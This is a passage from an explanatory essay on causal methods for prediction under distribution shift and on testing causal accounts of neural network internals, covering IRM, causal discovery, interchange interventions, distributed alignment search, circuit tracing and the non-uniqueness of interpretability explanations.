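Suppose the bank has records from a second region that differs only in its share of high earners, which is a quarter instead of half. The overall repayment rate is 70% in the first region and 60% in the second, so the empty set fails. Ownership fails too, because owners repay 86% of the time in the first region and 80% in the second. Income passes, both alone and together with ownership. Income is the only feature in both passing sets, so the method returns income, which is correct. But if the regions differed only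 in how ownership depends on income, the overall repayment rate would be 70% in both, so the empty set would pass and the method would return nothing.

Kostin and colleagues report that in practice the method often returns no causes, and the causes it does return may not be safe to use. If the available skin cancer data come from two populations that differ in only one of the causes, the method returns that cause alone. The error of a model that uses only that cause grows without limit if the other cause later shifts.

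Testing sets of pixels this way would be hopeless, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns its own features. It splits a model into a feature extractor φ and a classifier f. As Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, describe it, IRM minimises

Σₑ Rᵉ(f ∘ φ), where f must be the best classifier for φ's features in every environment e,

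and Rᵉ is the average loss in that environment. Suppose the colour of a digit matches its label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. The best classifier would trust colour more in the first than in the second, so no single classifier that uses colour can be the best in both. IRM should therefore learn to ignore colour.

Causal predictors don't always hold up when conditions change. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) trained models on digits whose colours matched the label in 90% and 80% of cases, then tested them on digits whose colours matched in only 10%. Ordinary training on the pooled data scored 27.2%, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) did worse. In this dataset the label affects the colour, and the paper attributes IRM's result to enforcing a kind of invariance that fits a different causal structure. A new method that inferred the structure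 from the data had the best score in the comparison, 45.2%, but guessing would have scored about 50%.

### Learning a graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms attempt the larger task of finding the arrows among all the variables. The classic PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair and removes a link if the two variables are independent once some set of other variables is held fixed. In the loan records, owners and renters with the same income repay at the same rate, so the algorithm removes the link between ownership and repayment. That leaves three possible graphs:

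H ← I → Y
H → I → Y
H ← I ← Y

All three graphs imply the same independence, so the algorithm returns the links without their directions. It can rule out H → I ← Y, because in that graph ownership and repayment would be unrelated in the population as a whole.

Even this partial answer depends on assumptions. One, called faithfulness, is that variables are independent only because of the graph's structure and never because effects cancel out. If a stable address raised owners' repayment rate by five points and mortgage costs lowered it by five, the algorithm's graph would wrongly show ownership as having no effect. PC also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects two of the variables and that there are no loops, such as missed payments leading to higher debts and then to more missed payments. The statistical tests also have to be right, which takes a lot of data when there are many variables.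 FCI, the algorithm that Sani and colleagues ran on images, doesn't need the assumption about unrecorded factors.

Data from experiments or varied environments can determine the direction of some causal arrows. In the second region, for example, fewer people had high incomes, but the repayment rate at each income level was the same. That fits an arrow from income to repayment, if we assume the regions differ in only one mechanism.

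### Simulations that favour causal features

Researchers can avoid having to find the causal graph by simulating data from one they choose. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated a study of lung cancer in which smoking and diet affect the disease, and unrecorded money problems affect both habits. Lung volume is a collider, meaning that both smoking and cancer affect it. Including it helps a model predict cancer but distorts the model's estimate of the effect of smoking.

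One set of models was trained on smoking, diet and lung volume, and another on smoking and diet only. On more data of the same kind, the models with all three features did slightly better. In a simulated clinical trial, participants then received financial support and treatment for their lung volume, so the old correlations no longer held. The models without lung volume did better in this trial.

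Choosing the right features was not always enough. In another simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9 but only one affected the outcome. Random forests attributed part of the effect to the other feature, because they leave out features at random during training and the correlated feature substitutes for the causal one when it is missing. A plain neural network estimated both effects almost correctly, but one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, made similar errors.

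*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more extreme simulation. Shape determined the label, while colour matched it 98% of the time in training and 2% in testing. An ordinary model's accuracy fell to 14% on the test data, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85%. In both studies the researchers knew the causal graph, chose the features accordingly, and changed exactly the relationships that the causal model ignored. The results confirm the theory, but they don't show how often real shifts are like this.

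### Tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt looked for such shifts in 16 prediction tasks that use tables of data on health, employment, education, benefits and politics. The data for each task divides naturally into domains, such as hospitals or groups of people, so they could train models on some domains and test them on another. They used published research to sort the features. In the diabetes task, they counted education and past smoking as causal. They counted obesity and diet as only "arguably causal", because diabetes can also change them, and high blood pressure as an effect.

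In a study of about 42,000 models, using all the features gave the best accuracy in the new domain on all 16 tasks, allowing for error bars. Models with all the features usually lost no more accuracy when moved to the new domain than models with only the causal features, and on seven tasks they lost significantly less. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks where the researchers could try it.

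The narrow causal sets were a weak test. They contained only 4 of 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital, and on seven tasks the models using them did little more than predict the most common answer. The theory's guarantee requires all the direct causes, which these sets probably lacked. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they were meant to include every cause in the data. Models using these sets came much closer to the performance of models using all the features, but never exceeded it.

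Algorithms did not choose better features than the researchers. Invariant causal prediction returned causes for only one of six tasks, PC for four of fourteen and FCI for one of fourteen. PC's output included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which reverses cause and effect. IRM and four related methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

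In a task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, removing the feature that recorded the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new domain. This was the strangest result, because the skill is clearly a cause of whether a student gets the answer right.

Tests on images had already given a similar result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* to compare methods on seven datasets, each with several domains. They found that carefully done ordinary training matched the best specialised methods. They also pointed out that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without seeing the new domain, since a researcher who uses data from that domain to choose them can make almost any method look good.

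One explanation, from *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025), is that the theorems behind these methods assume many varied training domains, but real datasets have only a few. Nobody can check from those few whether a feature is stable everywhere. A method that removes whatever varies between domains can also discard information it needs.

### What the replies dispute

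Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that Nastl and Hardt's tests did not meet the theory's conditions. Many features labelled as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most between domains, while for many non-causal features that relationship barely changed. They argue that either the labels were wrong or unrecorded factors were affecting the results.

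This explains the results, but it doesn't show that causal predictors will hold up in practice when conditions change. Nastl and Hardt also say that the theory is sound but that its assumptions fail in these datasets. If experts who consult the research literature can't pick out the stable causes, a bank will struggle to do so too.

Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise,

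where x is the causal feature and r is a list of features they call non-causal. With s = 1 in both training and testing, using everything wins. If s changes to −1 for testing, using x alone wins. But r appears in the equation that produces y, so in a structural causal model it would count as a cause whose effect has reversed. The simulation shows that stable features beat unstable ones, which nobody disputes.

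Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. A state's economic policies, for example, might affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. The relationship between recorded income and food stamps then varies by state, and a non-causal feature can help by carrying information about the policies. They repeated the comparison on datasets from the same benchmark and obtained these average accuracies in new domains:

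| Training method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx, which penalises unequal errors across domains | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Using all the features was not always best here, although the differences from the arguably causal sets are small. The two methods designed for invariance did worst. These figures average over five random choices of settings, which may disadvantage methods that need careful tuning. The evidence for hidden confounders is also indirect. The researchers measured large changes between domains and asked GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders, but differences in eligibility rules between states would produce such changes even without a confounder.

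Kostin and colleagues suggest collecting a few labelled cases from the new conditions to choose between the causal and the full model. They proved that the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two models' errors, and that no method can choose reliably with far fewer. If a large shift makes one model much worse than the other, a few cases are therefore enough to tell which to use. In the skin cancer example, using eight cases instead of four eliminated most of the procedure's mistakes. A bank would learn which model was better only after making some loans and waiting to see whether the new borrowers repaid.

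### Must a robust system have learned a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) reverses the question of whether building in causal knowledge makes a predictor robust. It proves that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, however it was trained.

Their proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Imagine a lender who knows what has changed in the market but sees no individual applications, and who approves loans when the chance of repayment is at least 80%. Everyone now has a low income, so 50% would repay, and the lender refuses. Next, a guarantor promises to repay a randomly chosen fraction q of the loans. The chance of repayment becomes

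q + (1 − q) × 0.5,

which reaches 0.8 when q is 0.6. An observer who sees only that the lender's decision switches at 60% can work backwards to the 50%.

The same method shows which causal arrows exist. If the government gives everyone a home, a good lender switches at q = 1/3, because 70% would repay without the guarantor. If the government takes everyone's home away, the lender also switches at 1/3, so ownership has no effect on repayment. A lender who mistook the correlation in the records for an effect would expect 86% of the new owners to repay and would lose money by approving them without a guarantor.

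Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all environments, an agent's perfect decisions under all such changes, and random mixtures of them, determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's success. If the decisions are slightly worse than perfect, the recovered model may miss weak arrows, and its error grows in proportion to the loss when the loss is small. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to make nearly optimal decisions under these shifts.

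The theorem covers decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to those that do. Its main condition is very demanding, because the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. Good accuracy in one new hospital or state falls far short of this, so the full models that did well in Nastl and Hardt's tests may not have learned any causal structure. The theorem also doesn't show how a network represents causal knowledge internally, because it is based only on the network's decisions.

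Training data and assumptions limit how well an ordinarily trained system can adapt to new conditions, whether or not somebody drew a causal graph. Training on varied environments could teach a neural network a causal model that nobody built in. But records from a single market leave open whether income affects ownership or ownership affects income. Richens and Everitt describe this kind of gap as a causal discovery problem within the problem of adapting to new conditions. A larger network trained on the same records would still face it.

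## Testing a causal account of a network's internals

Market records may not be enough to establish cause and effect, but a bank that uses a neural network can read every value the network computes on the way to an output, replace any of them, and let the rest of the computation continue. The bank therefore doesn't have to rely on a surrogate model fitted to the network's inputs and outputs. The same is true for anyone who downloads a model with published weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

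*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares researchers who study a neural network's internals to brain scientists who could record and alter any activity in a brain with unlimited precision. Even with that access, researchers would still want a short algorithm that people can follow and evidence that the network carries it out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions under which an algorithm faithfully describes a network.

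### Swapping values between runs

The basic experiment is activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and saves some of its internal values. They run it again on another input, the base, replace the corresponding values with the saved ones partway through, and look at the output. Because the network produced the saved values on a real input, the test is more realistic than setting a neuron to an arbitrary number. However, the combination of saved and base values may still be one that no input would produce.

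Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and we suspect that it first computes P = a + b and then adds c. We also guess which neurons hold P. On (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), P should be 9. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but overwrite those neurons with their values from (4, 5, 6), the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 under our hypothesis. If the output is still 6, the hypothesis is wrong or we picked the wrong neurons.

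An output of 12 would be encouraging, but other hypotheses predict it too:

| What the overwritten neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

Every number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than the one it replaces, so all the partial sums lead to the same output. The source (4, 6, 10) separates them. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy,

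IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap],

where D is the set of pairs of base and source inputs, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. It resembles fidelity, except that it compares the network and the algorithm after an intervention on their insides.

If the two match under every corresponding intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Formally,

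τ(N with intervention i, run on x) = A with intervention ω(i), run on τ(x),

where N is the network, A is the algorithm, τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on N into interventions on A. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* fits LIME into this framework as a very simple case, in which the algorithm has an input and an output but nothing in between.

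A perfect score on these swaps doesn't prove that the network has added a and b. Neurons that store the two numbers separately would also pass, because replacing both numbers has the same effect as replacing their sum. We can check for this by looking for a smaller part of the network's state that holds only a. If swapping that part changes the output from 6 to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the neurons were storing a separately.

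### Variables spread across neurons

Researchers used to assume that each variable had its own group of neurons, and they searched by trying one group after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example of a tiny network where this fails. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it answers yes only if both are 1:

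h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
Answer yes if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

Suppose we guess that h₁ holds x₁. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, so swapping x₁ should change the answer from no to yes. Overwriting h₁ changes it from −0.34 to 0.60, but h₂ is still 0.94. The total is 1.54, and the answer is still no.

The network represents x₁ as a direction, not in a single neuron. If we plot h₁ and h₂ on a graph, this direction is tilted 20 degrees from the h₁ axis. Moving the base's point one unit in that direction takes it to (0.60, 1.28). The total is now 1.88, and the answer is yes, as the hypothesis predicted.

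A layer with 768 neurons has 768 axes instead of two, so nobody can find the right direction by eye. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds it by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. It computes

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base),

where h_base and h_source are the layer's values on the two inputs, and the columns of R are the directions that supposedly hold the variable. The formula replaces the base's position along those directions with the source's and leaves everything else alone. The search then runs the rest of the network, compares its output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts R to reduce the error. The network's own weights don't change.

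In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on a puzzle about four objects. The right answer is yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Psychologists have used similar puzzles to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The network solved the puzzle perfectly, and the question was what it computed on the way. These are the interchange intervention accuracies for its first layer:

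| Hypothesis about what the layer holds | Learned directions | Best group of neurons found by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.88–1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.85–0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50 |

The ranges cover different layer sizes and numbers of directions. Someone who tested only groups of neurons would have wrongly rejected the first hypothesis. The researchers also looked for the first object's identity within the directions that held "the first pair matches", and scored no better than chance (0.50–0.51). So the layer seems to hold whether the pair matches, rather than the identities of the two objects. The scores are the best of three attempts and come from the same examples that the search used, so they may be somewhat too high.

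Geiger and colleagues got a different result in a second experiment, on a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, such as whether talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car. They hypothesized that the network stores whether "taxi" implies "car" and whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. This hypothesis scored a perfect 1.00 in the ninth layer. But within the directions that seemed to hold the implication, they found a part that held only the first of the two words, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. The network was apparently storing both words and had not yet computed whether one implied the other.

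The search looks for directions that make the hypothesis succeed, so it might find some even when the hypothesis is false. To check, the researchers ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on the matching puzzle. The search failed in small networks, as it should. But the score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search through. A high score is therefore less convincing for a very wide layer.

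Proofs and experiments confirm that several accounts of a network can pass the same tests, and methods that allow more than rotations can make this problem worse. Without restrictions on how we translate between a system and an algorithm, we could credit the system with too many algorithms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* therefore defines implementing an algorithm relative to a suitable class of translations.

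### When one algorithm doesn't fit every input

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) carried out the addition experiment on a real network in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Then they used distributed alignment search to test seven hypotheses about which value each layer holds: a, b, c, a + b, a + c, b + c or a + b + c.

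Up to GPT-2's fourth layer, researchers could locate each of the numbers a, b and c separately. By the eleventh, they could locate only the total. In between, none of the informative hypotheses was fully accurate. The hypothesis based on the sum a + b was more accurate than those based on the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at b it can use a but not c.

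The hypothesis that a layer holds the total had a perfect score everywhere, but we learn almost nothing about the network from it. If we replace enough of the network's state with its state from the source input, the network will output the source's answer, however it computes that answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model.

A middling score is hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the hypothesis might be right about most inputs, or it might be a misleading description of all of them. Pîslar and colleagues deal with this by using different algorithms for different inputs. For example, a combined model could add a and b first when a is small, add b and c first when a is larger, and fall back on the trivial model for the rest. They measure its faithfulness by the interchange intervention accuracy, and its strength by

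strength = 1 − (number of inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (number of all inputs).

Faithfulness and strength trade off against each other. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every input to a specific algorithm gives full strength, but more of the swaps may fail.

To build a combined model, researchers first test each algorithm on every pair of inputs. For each algorithm, they rank the inputs by how often swaps involving them succeed, then add inputs to a group in that order, stopping before the group's accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

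On the addition task, combined models covered more inputs than single algorithms when the accuracy threshold was 90% or higher. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to evaluate 64 logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". With a threshold of 100%, one combination covered 75% of the expressions and another covered 88%, while the single algorithms they combined covered at most half. With a threshold of 80%, every model covered every expression, so an accuracy of 80% is too low to distinguish the hypotheses on this task.

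These combinations describe where each algorithm works more than they explain why the network would switch between them. The procedure groups inputs because their swaps succeeded, and the inputs in a group need not have anything else in common. It also uses every possible input, so none are left to check whether the grouping generalizes.

### Circuit tracing

All of these tests start with a hypothesis. We can list the plausible algorithms for adding three numbers, but not for everything a large language model does. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing that generates hypotheses from the model itself. It begins by building a kind of surrogate that imitates the model's internal activity as well as its output.

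Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. The neurons in MLP layers are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces these neurons with a "cross-layer transcoder", which has far more units but activates only a few at a time. Many of these units, which Anthropic calls "features", respond to something recognizable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

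Each unit reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer l is

ŷₗ = Σ D(k→l) × aₖ,

where the sum runs over layer l and all earlier layers k, aₖ lists how active each unit in layer k is, and D(k→l) contains the weights from those units to layer l. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₗ and the real output, plus a penalty for having many active units. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million units, of which 88 were active at a time on average, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the figures were 30 million units, 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

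Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next word (or part of a word) matched the original's only 50% of the time. The test was difficult because, from a varied set of texts, the researchers kept only cases that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to it, and small errors in early layers can grow in later ones.

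To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model for that prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and fix the attention patterns (how strongly each word draws on the others) at their original values. This "local replacement model" matches the original exactly, but only because of the corrections, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. Its advantage is that the direct effect of one unit on another becomes a simple product:

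effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t).

The software draws these effects as arrows in an "attribution graph" that runs from the words of the prompt to the output. The corrections appear as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar units by hand.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

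In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both a route through units for Texas and a more direct one.

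The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but barely affected the units for saying a capital. When the researchers replaced the active Texas units with the California units from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". As with the output of 12 in the addition example, the hypothesis predicts this answer, which would be hard to explain if the Texas units played no role.

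Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers in a less expected way. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one route that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit from 6 and 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the units for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The rough size stayed the same, but the last digit was the one for 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the units for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

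Some of these checks are easier to pass than they look. Suppose a graph shows that unit A activates unit B, B activates unit C, and C makes a certain word more likely. Because of how the researchers intervene, suppressing A weakens B almost automatically, so only the effects on C and the final word really test the graph. The researchers also often had to push units well below zero to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers where the intervention had the most effect.

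In a broader test across 20 prompts, they switched off each unit in turn and compared the effects on later units with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly. They also made the same small changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but after several more layers they differed much more, especially in size. The graphs are therefore better evidence about a few neighbouring steps than about a long chain.

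The transcoder can also make the computation look simpler than it is. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen units activating one another. The cross-layer version compressed the chain into units in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents how the original model works if that model builds up the signal gradually.

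The graphs show what information attention moved, but not why it went where it did. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to units that mark the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A follow-up in July 2025 added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, according to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of its interpretability research. By default, the graphs also omit units that stay inactive because something suppresses them.

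Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers use the graphs to generate hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the original model.

### Agreement since 2025

Anthropic released its tools for use on models with published weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Other researchers have since applied the approach more widely. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images as well as text. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods of studying networks' internals are good enough to deal with crucial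 failures that tests of behaviour don't address well.

Reported agreement varies widely with the model and the test. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time on prompts from the study's own tasks. This is a much narrower test than Anthropic's varied texts. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], and reports that the pictures were qualitatively the same as the original's, though some details differed.

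Transcoders have improved. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained one on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their method activates exactly 360 units for each token, and the model determines how they are divided among the layers. It left 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for the type of transcoder that Anthropic had used, which activated 452 units. Most of the middle layers received more than an equal share, because their outputs are the hardest to reconstruct.

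Zhuo and colleagues also scored the resulting attribution graphs on how much of the influence passes through interpretable units instead of error nodes. Graphs from their method scored higher than those from the alternatives they tested. These scores can't be compared with Anthropic's 50% or the 98.7%, which measure how often outputs match. Neither kind of score measures whether the replacement responds to interventions as the original does, so a replacement could do well on both and still reach its answers by different steps.

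## How many explanations pass the same tests

When an explanation correctly predicts the result of swapping a network's internal values, other explanations may predict it too, as three did for the output of 12 in the addition example. For a large network, nobody can list all the alternatives.

### What a sentiment experiment can show

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to match each claim about a network to one of Pearl's three levels, and then to state what the evidence leaves undetermined. One of their examples is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal state. A researcher records a language model's state at layer 12 on many texts and trains a probe to predict whether each text is positive or negative. The probe is right 92% of the time on new texts.

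| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 | Sentiment is readable from that layer | Whether the model uses it |
| Changing the state at layer 12 changes the output | The change has this effect on the prompts tried | Whether the model normally works this way, and whether other parts could do the same job |
| On one text, a different state would have changed the output | A claim about that text | What would happen on other texts |

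Joshi and colleagues cite research on BERT that found no correlation between a probe's accuracy at reading a property and how much BERT relied on that property to predict words. They also cite evidence that probes can score well on randomly assigned labels by memorising them.

An intervention can show that a change inside the model affects its output, but more than one explanation may still fit the result. If adding a direction to the model's state makes its writing more positive, we have found a way to control sentiment. But the direction may also carry politeness or topic, and other directions may work equally well. Switching off a component may also have no effect because another one takes over. Neither result justifies calling the direction or component "the sentiment mechanism", because that implies there is only one.

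Joshi and colleagues also hold that swapping internal values can't by itself answer the third kind of question, because the answer requires a model of what stays fixed. This seems too strict for a deterministic network, since anyone with its weights can rerun the same text with a different internal state and see what happens. But if the question is about a concept, such as what the model would have written had the text been less positive, someone still has to decide which internal change counts as "less positive".

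To measure how often papers' wording outruns their evidence, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 186 claims from 50 papers. Of these, 53.5% used wording that a reader could take to mean more than the method showed. Typically, researchers had done an intervention and then written that a component "encodes" something, or that they had found "the" circuit. Excluding claims whose only problem was a conventional phrase lowers the share to 47%. The language models used for grading agreed with one another only moderately, and the papers weren't a random sample. Joshi and colleagues add that the figure concerns wording and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

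### Many accounts of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check a very large number of explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it in two ways:

- Starting from the wiring, they listed every circuit (a subset of the neurons and connections) and kept those that computed XOR correctly on their own. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted each neuron's activity.
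- Starting from an algorithm, they took a formula for XOR, such as "at least one, and not both", and looked for neurons that responded to interchange interventions as its intermediate steps should.

One search found 85 working circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The other tried only two formulas but found 159 perfect placements, with some for each formula.

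Some of these disagreements are shallow. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar network neuron by neuron. In one of its circuits, a neuron's activation was low when both inputs were 1, middling when only one was, and high when neither was. The neuron computes "not both" if we draw the line between "off" and "on" at −0.003, and "neither" if we draw it at 0.321. Each label captures only one of the two distinctions the neuron makes. Two of the formulas that passed the interchange tests, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", used the same neurons and differed only in which value they called 1. The totals therefore overstate the number of truly different explanations, although other explanations involved different neurons or extra steps.

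Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

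These are toy networks, and a full count on a language model is impossible. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

Rudin objected that surrogates can match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. The same can happen when an explanation of a network's internals matches its responses to interventions. But interventions still rule out some explanations that outputs can't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example where a network copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1.

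| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction if only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction if only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction if both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations match the network's ordinary outputs. Choosing the simplest explanation would mean rejecting the correct one, with no basis for choosing between the other two, since A and B play identical roles. The two interventions rule out both incorrect explanations. If one candidate is exactly right, further interventions can eliminate its rivals without ever eliminating it. In a large network, though, researchers may not know which interventions to try, because a backup route may operate only in some contexts.

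One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. The reply works for someone who steers a model only in ways that researchers have already tested, but it is less reassuring when rival explanations predict different results for an untested change. For people who want uniqueness, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify leaving any part out.

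### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

An interchange test needs a mapping between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one such mapping. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. How many explanations pass also depends on which mappings researchers allow. Distributed alignment search, for example, allows only rotations.

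Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every reversible mapping, any algorithm for a task will match any network under these conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are,
- different inputs always produce different states in every layer,
- for every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it,
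- the network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, and
- the network performs the task correctly.

The conditions on states explain why the result holds. If every input produces a different state, the state identifies the input, and a complex enough mapping can compute any value the algorithm uses. After a swap, the mapping can also produce a state that leads to the output the algorithm specifies, in which case the mapping performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

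In practice, non-linear mappings matched algorithms even to networks that couldn't do the task. In one experiment, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first records which name the sentence repeats. With non-linear mappings, the algorithm scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights. With linear mappings, it scored close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

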